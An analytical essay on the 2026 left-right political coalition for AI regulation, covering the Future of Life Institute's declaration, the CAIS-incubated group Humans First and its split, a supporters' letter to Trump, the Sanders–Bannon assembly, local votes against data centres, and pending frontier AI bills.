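The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky had noticed that companies' views came to dominate other events because the companies were so large and paid for so much. The institute had, in a sense, already tried an unlikely alliance with the industry before it turned to Bannon and the unions. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed an earlier set of principles that it drew up in 2017. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran corporations racing to build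 artificial general intelligence.

Even the least popular principle had the support of 94% of those present. They agreed, for example, that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Joe Allen, who attended, was surprised by how quickly they agreed, and compared AI to poison in the water supply, which hardly anyone would defend. The organisers chose the guests and left out the people most likely to disagree, which makes the figure a little less impressive.

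In March the institute published the declaration, which has 33 principles under five headings. According to a later count on its official page, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The signatories included at least one industry figure, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's work on AI.

Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee any political opposition to the declaration from left or right. Opposition came within weeks, though most of it targeted an organisation Allen had helped to start.

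### Humans First

Humans First grew out of the AI safety movement. Allen had used the phrase "humans first" since about May 2025 to sum up his views on AI. He says he began discussing an organisation that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and lobbying nonprofit. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026. One of its organisers told NBC News, in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money, which it would repay from donations.

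The coalition began with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer.

CAIS had asked several people who could run the conservative half. One was Brendan Steinhauser, who leads another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, and once worked as an organiser in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He recommended Kremer because she could get large numbers of ordinary people to turn up and was good with reporters. She had organised some of the Tea Party's first protests and national bus tours, and later founded several groups to support Trump.

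She had also promoted the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad, and had denied that Trump lost the 2020 election. She helped get the permit for the rally of January 6, 2021. Rioters attacked the Capitol after the rally, but she took no part in the attack. Her record repels many people on the left, but it also makes it hard for Trump's supporters to call her disloyal. All of it was public, so CAIS could hardly say that it discovered its partner's politics late, as the Future of Life Institute said about Nya Dagbladet.

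The group asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors. It also campaigned in Florida for Republican Governor DeSantis's AI bill. According to Spitfire News, the state senate passed the bill, but the Republican speaker of the Florida House would not allow a vote, and Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

### A front for effective altruists

About 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church in March. Half an hour after it began, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, shared an essay calling the group a front. His post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". Most people who saw the post had probably never heard of Humans First.

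In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists have rich progressive donors and little credibility with conservatives, so they had built an "astroturf" (fake grassroots) group that looked populist to sell their regulations to the right. CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel thought the real purpose was to censor what AI systems say.

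Much of the essay's factual account is true. CAIS staff set the group up, CAIS lent it money, and they looked for a conservative with the right credentials to lead half of it. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, confirms that the funder gave CAIS over $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. But a shared funder doesn't prove that anyone gave Kremer orders, and nothing in the essay shows a plan for censorship. Schachtel allowed that Bannon and Beck may have reached their views on AI independently, and accused the organisers of having "harvested" them, a term that fairly describes most coalition-building.

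Allen denied that anyone had fooled him. CAIS replied that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she didn't know who he was, and that he had given CAIS nothing for several years. By the summer Humans First still owed CAIS the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. Publishing the amount and terms at the start would have left Sacks less to reveal, though it would not have satisfied him.

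### The split

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Kremer, working for an America First AI policy. She told the Washington Examiner that the mixed group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked in completely different ways. She gave Transformer a better reason, which was that an organiser needs the trust of her own movement, and Harris's supporters and Trump's would not trust each other's leaders.

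Transformer argues that the attacks from the right also played a significant part. Trump listened to several of the critics, and he tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. This is the pressure Crosson described, in which a party's leaders expect a group to prove its loyalty on every issue. It was strongest in the party in power, whose help the safety movement most wanted.

The group's left wing was supposed to become a separate organisation. Its head, McCoy, worked on this for a while but left within months. Allen, whose phrase gave the group its name, left in the same period because he had wanted a movement with no party at all, and he admitted that nonpartisanship might be a "pipe dream". Kremer hired six advisers and staff, several of whom had worked for Trump's campaigns. One, Cathy Latham, had signed a false certificate saying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

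The accusations against Humans First continued after it became openly conservative. In June an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog, found that the group was using Action Network, software for progressive campaigns. Berrien then cited the climate activist and the Harris organiser on its staff in *Fake MAGA?*, written for the conservative Daily Wire. He also treated the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from America First, but it had called itself nonpartisan in March and adopted America First in April. The co-leader of an industry-backed political committee compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille.

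These critics may have had little effect on anyone who wasn't already following the quarrel. In July Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. More than 30 people turned out in Kenilworth, New Jersey, to oppose one planned for their borough. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, had received an email from progressives who feared that Humans First stood for white nationalism and immigration raids. She learned only that day, from a reporter, that Kremer had helped to organise January 6, and said her focus was on the data centre. Most of the other protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

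Residents who don't know who their partner is haven't really agreed to accept allies regardless of their politics. They may feel differently about the partnership if Kremer's group later uses the sign-up list for another campaign.

### The letter to Trump

In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, signed a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies released them. Humans First organised the letter. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, it compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and asked for the checks to be mandatory. Most people in the White House wanted light regulation, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

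Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, according to the law firm briefing *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026). CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* reports that the administration had considered mandatory checks but dropped them. Instead, companies would voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The signatories had asked for testing and a power to refuse approval, but got only testing, which companies could decline.

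The administration soon also used export controls to restrict who could use certain models. HSF Kramer thinks the threat of such controls made the voluntary scheme less voluntary than it sounded. A memorandum of 6 June banned the government from using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with January 2025, when Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's rules on advanced models.

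Trump's policy had changed considerably in 18 months, but the letter can't explain much of the change. Before it appeared, Axios had reported that the White House was considering stricter rules because more powerful models were coming, and the administration gave national security as its reason. A letter from loyal supporters could plausibly have made it easier for Trump to change course without seeming to give in to Democrats. That is the main thing a right-wing partner could offer that a left-wing one couldn't, but there is no direct evidence that the letter had this effect.

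### Sanders, Bannon and China

The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Bernie Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon followed him on stage and said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Other participants included the economist Daron Acemoglu, Kremer, the presidents of two large union organisations, clergy, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Critics on the left objected to some of the people involved.

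The speakers agreed much more about the danger than about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first, and then regulate AI at home. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders favoured a law, while Bannon preferred an executive order from Trump because he thought legislation would take too long.

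The disagreement over China hurts the coalition because its opponents rely so heavily on arguments about China. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saying that weekend that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and Trump telling reporters that whoever wins AI wins. The two most famous speakers would have answered Johnson's objection in nearly opposite ways. A mixed coalition is a good answer to someone who calls AI regulation a left-wing plot, but Johnson had made a different objection.

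Their positions could be compatible. Export controls might slow China down enough that the United States could risk pausing too, or give Beijing a reason to negotiate. But Beijing may also decide that a treaty offer is a trick if it has just lost its supply of chips. Miller had taken a third position in the speech, that neither country should want to win. A coalition can put off this argument while it only has to sign statements of principle, but any bill that slows American companies will revive it.

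### Who relies on the argument

People joined for very different reasons, and most of them never needed to believe that everyone might soon be dead.

| Participant | Main reasons given | Expectation of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Miller | Extinction, then the loss of work, marriage and religion | Puts it well above 50% |
| Joe Allen | "Transhumanism", the wish to overcome human limits through technology | Rejects the forecast |
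| Amy Kremer | Children manipulated by chatbots, and the power of technology companies | Not among the reasons she gives |
| Randi Weingarten | Safeguards for children and schools | Not among the reasons she gives |
| Steve Bannon | Jobs, oligarchs and China | Warns of potentially catastrophic risks |
| Bernie Sanders | The power of AI billionaires | Warns of potentially catastrophic risks |
| Renee Spaziani | A data centre in her area | Not among the reasons she gives |

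Allen told Transformer that he never believed AI would lead to collective ruin, but found the "doomers'" warnings compelling enough to build a movement on, even if they were exaggerated. The safety groups therefore had a partner who doubted their central claim but thought it useful, and opponents could use his admission against the coalition.

For a union leader or an angry resident, working with the other party on AI is ordinary politics. They can see the harm they want to stop, and would want to stop it even if nobody had ever heard of superintelligence. The argument matters mainly to Miller and to the people at the Future of Life Institute and CAIS who built the coalition, and even they seldom mention a date. Participants in New Orleans kept repeating the priority version. McCoy gave another form of it in Manhattan when he told people to fight over their other disagreements, but "not under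 the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

The coalition is therefore a weaker test of the argument than it looks. Its success may show only that people with ordinary grievances can work together. Many members could also leave satisfied while the risk of extinction stayed the same. For example, a company could resolve much of Kremer's complaint by making its chatbots safe for children.

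### The autumn campaigns

The two sides mostly campaigned apart after the assembly. On 16 October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Four days later another group, Irreplaceable, led a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, most of them progressive, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE. Humans First is not on the list. Activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and called on Congress to act (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*).

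This is close to the "supportive non-coordination" that some safety advocates had recommended, whether or not anyone planned it. Neither Schools Drop ICE nor a group seeking visa restrictions had to defend the other. But if the movement's progressive side is the louder one, Republicans may still come to see a freeze as a left-wing demand.

Irreplaceable advertised the walkout with seven quotations about the dangers of AI. Five came from people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them, and the other two came from Sanders and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. None came from Bannon or any other conservative. The organisers evidently thought the industry's own warnings would persuade their supporters best.

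The coalition's achievements in September are very hard to measure because warnings from within the AI industry came at the same time. A researcher resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman warned on 14 September that people could lose control of the future to AI. The assembly met on 15 September. The warnings didn't cause it, since the Future of Life Institute had presumably planned a full-day meeting before them, but they probably brought it much of its attention. They would also have put pressure on Congress without Sanders and Bannon.

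### Ballots and bills

Voters dealt the industry its clearest defeats on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

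Humans First can claim a small share of the credit, since it held protests in July and planned a bus tour against data centres for September. But residents in Kenilworth had been fighting the project at council meetings before they joined Humans First's day of protest. High electricity prices would have angered voters in both parties without a coalition. The US House had scheduled a September vote on a bill to protect households from higher energy costs, which NPR called a nod to voters' anxiety.

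It is also unclear how much these votes reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company that loses a site in one town can often build in another. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow the most dangerous research or mainly raise the price of ordinary services. Someone who joined the coalition to prevent extinction can count the votes as evidence of public anger, but only tentatively as a gain in safety.

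None of the frontier AI bills before Congress had become law by early December. Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, close to the one called for in the October 2025 statement that Bannon signed. But Bannon wanted Trump to act instead, so sharing a stage did not lead the two sides to support the same bill.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

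| Proposal | Known backing | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

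The MONITOR Act contains almost exactly what Trump's supporters asked for in May. Its sponsor, Adam Schiff, led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, so the bill will be an unusually good test of whether they want the policy enough to support it when it comes from him. If Bannon and Kremer lobbied for it, they would take a much larger political risk than they would by signing a list of principles, and that risk would make the left–right coalition more credible to Republicans.

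After a year of bipartisan statements, only one Republican is backing the draft SAFE AI Act. That is a modest result, but it may still matter because the act would do the most to slow AI down. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then unless developers slow down. People who joined the coalition because they thought time was short have helped build support for laws that, on their own forecasts, may arrive too late. Laws this slow to take effect also need defenders after the next presidential election.

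### The costs so far

Most of the visible harm has been to Humans First, which lost its left wing and two of its best-known organisers. People close to the president have also questioned safety groups about their money, and people on the left have questioned them about Bannon. None of this seems to have stopped the safety groups from working. Sacks would probably have attacked them anyway, since he opposed their policies before Humans First existed.

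The coalition's joint statements lasted better than its joint organisation. The declaration continued to collect signatures after Humans First split, and Kremer and McCoy's different loyalties would not have mattered if they had only had to sign the same statement. This is one case, and the White House's hostility would have strained any mixed group, but it fits the earlier evidence that allies quarrel less when they have less to share.

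Bannon's side has also begun to get some of what it wanted. In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes as a move against China. Trump's officials had their own reasons, and the coalition can't take much credit. But the rules meet one of Bannon's demands while leaving American companies free to build what they like. If he now loses interest in regulating those companies, the safety groups will lose a partner because of a policy that many of them didn't ask for.

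The coalition's slowest harms have not had time to appear. In 2026, critics were still blaming the population movement for the anti-immigration campaign that John Tanton began decades earlier. Humans First already wants visa restrictions. If Kremer is right that the group is now independent, CAIS can ask for its loan back but has no say in which immigration restrictions the group seeks.
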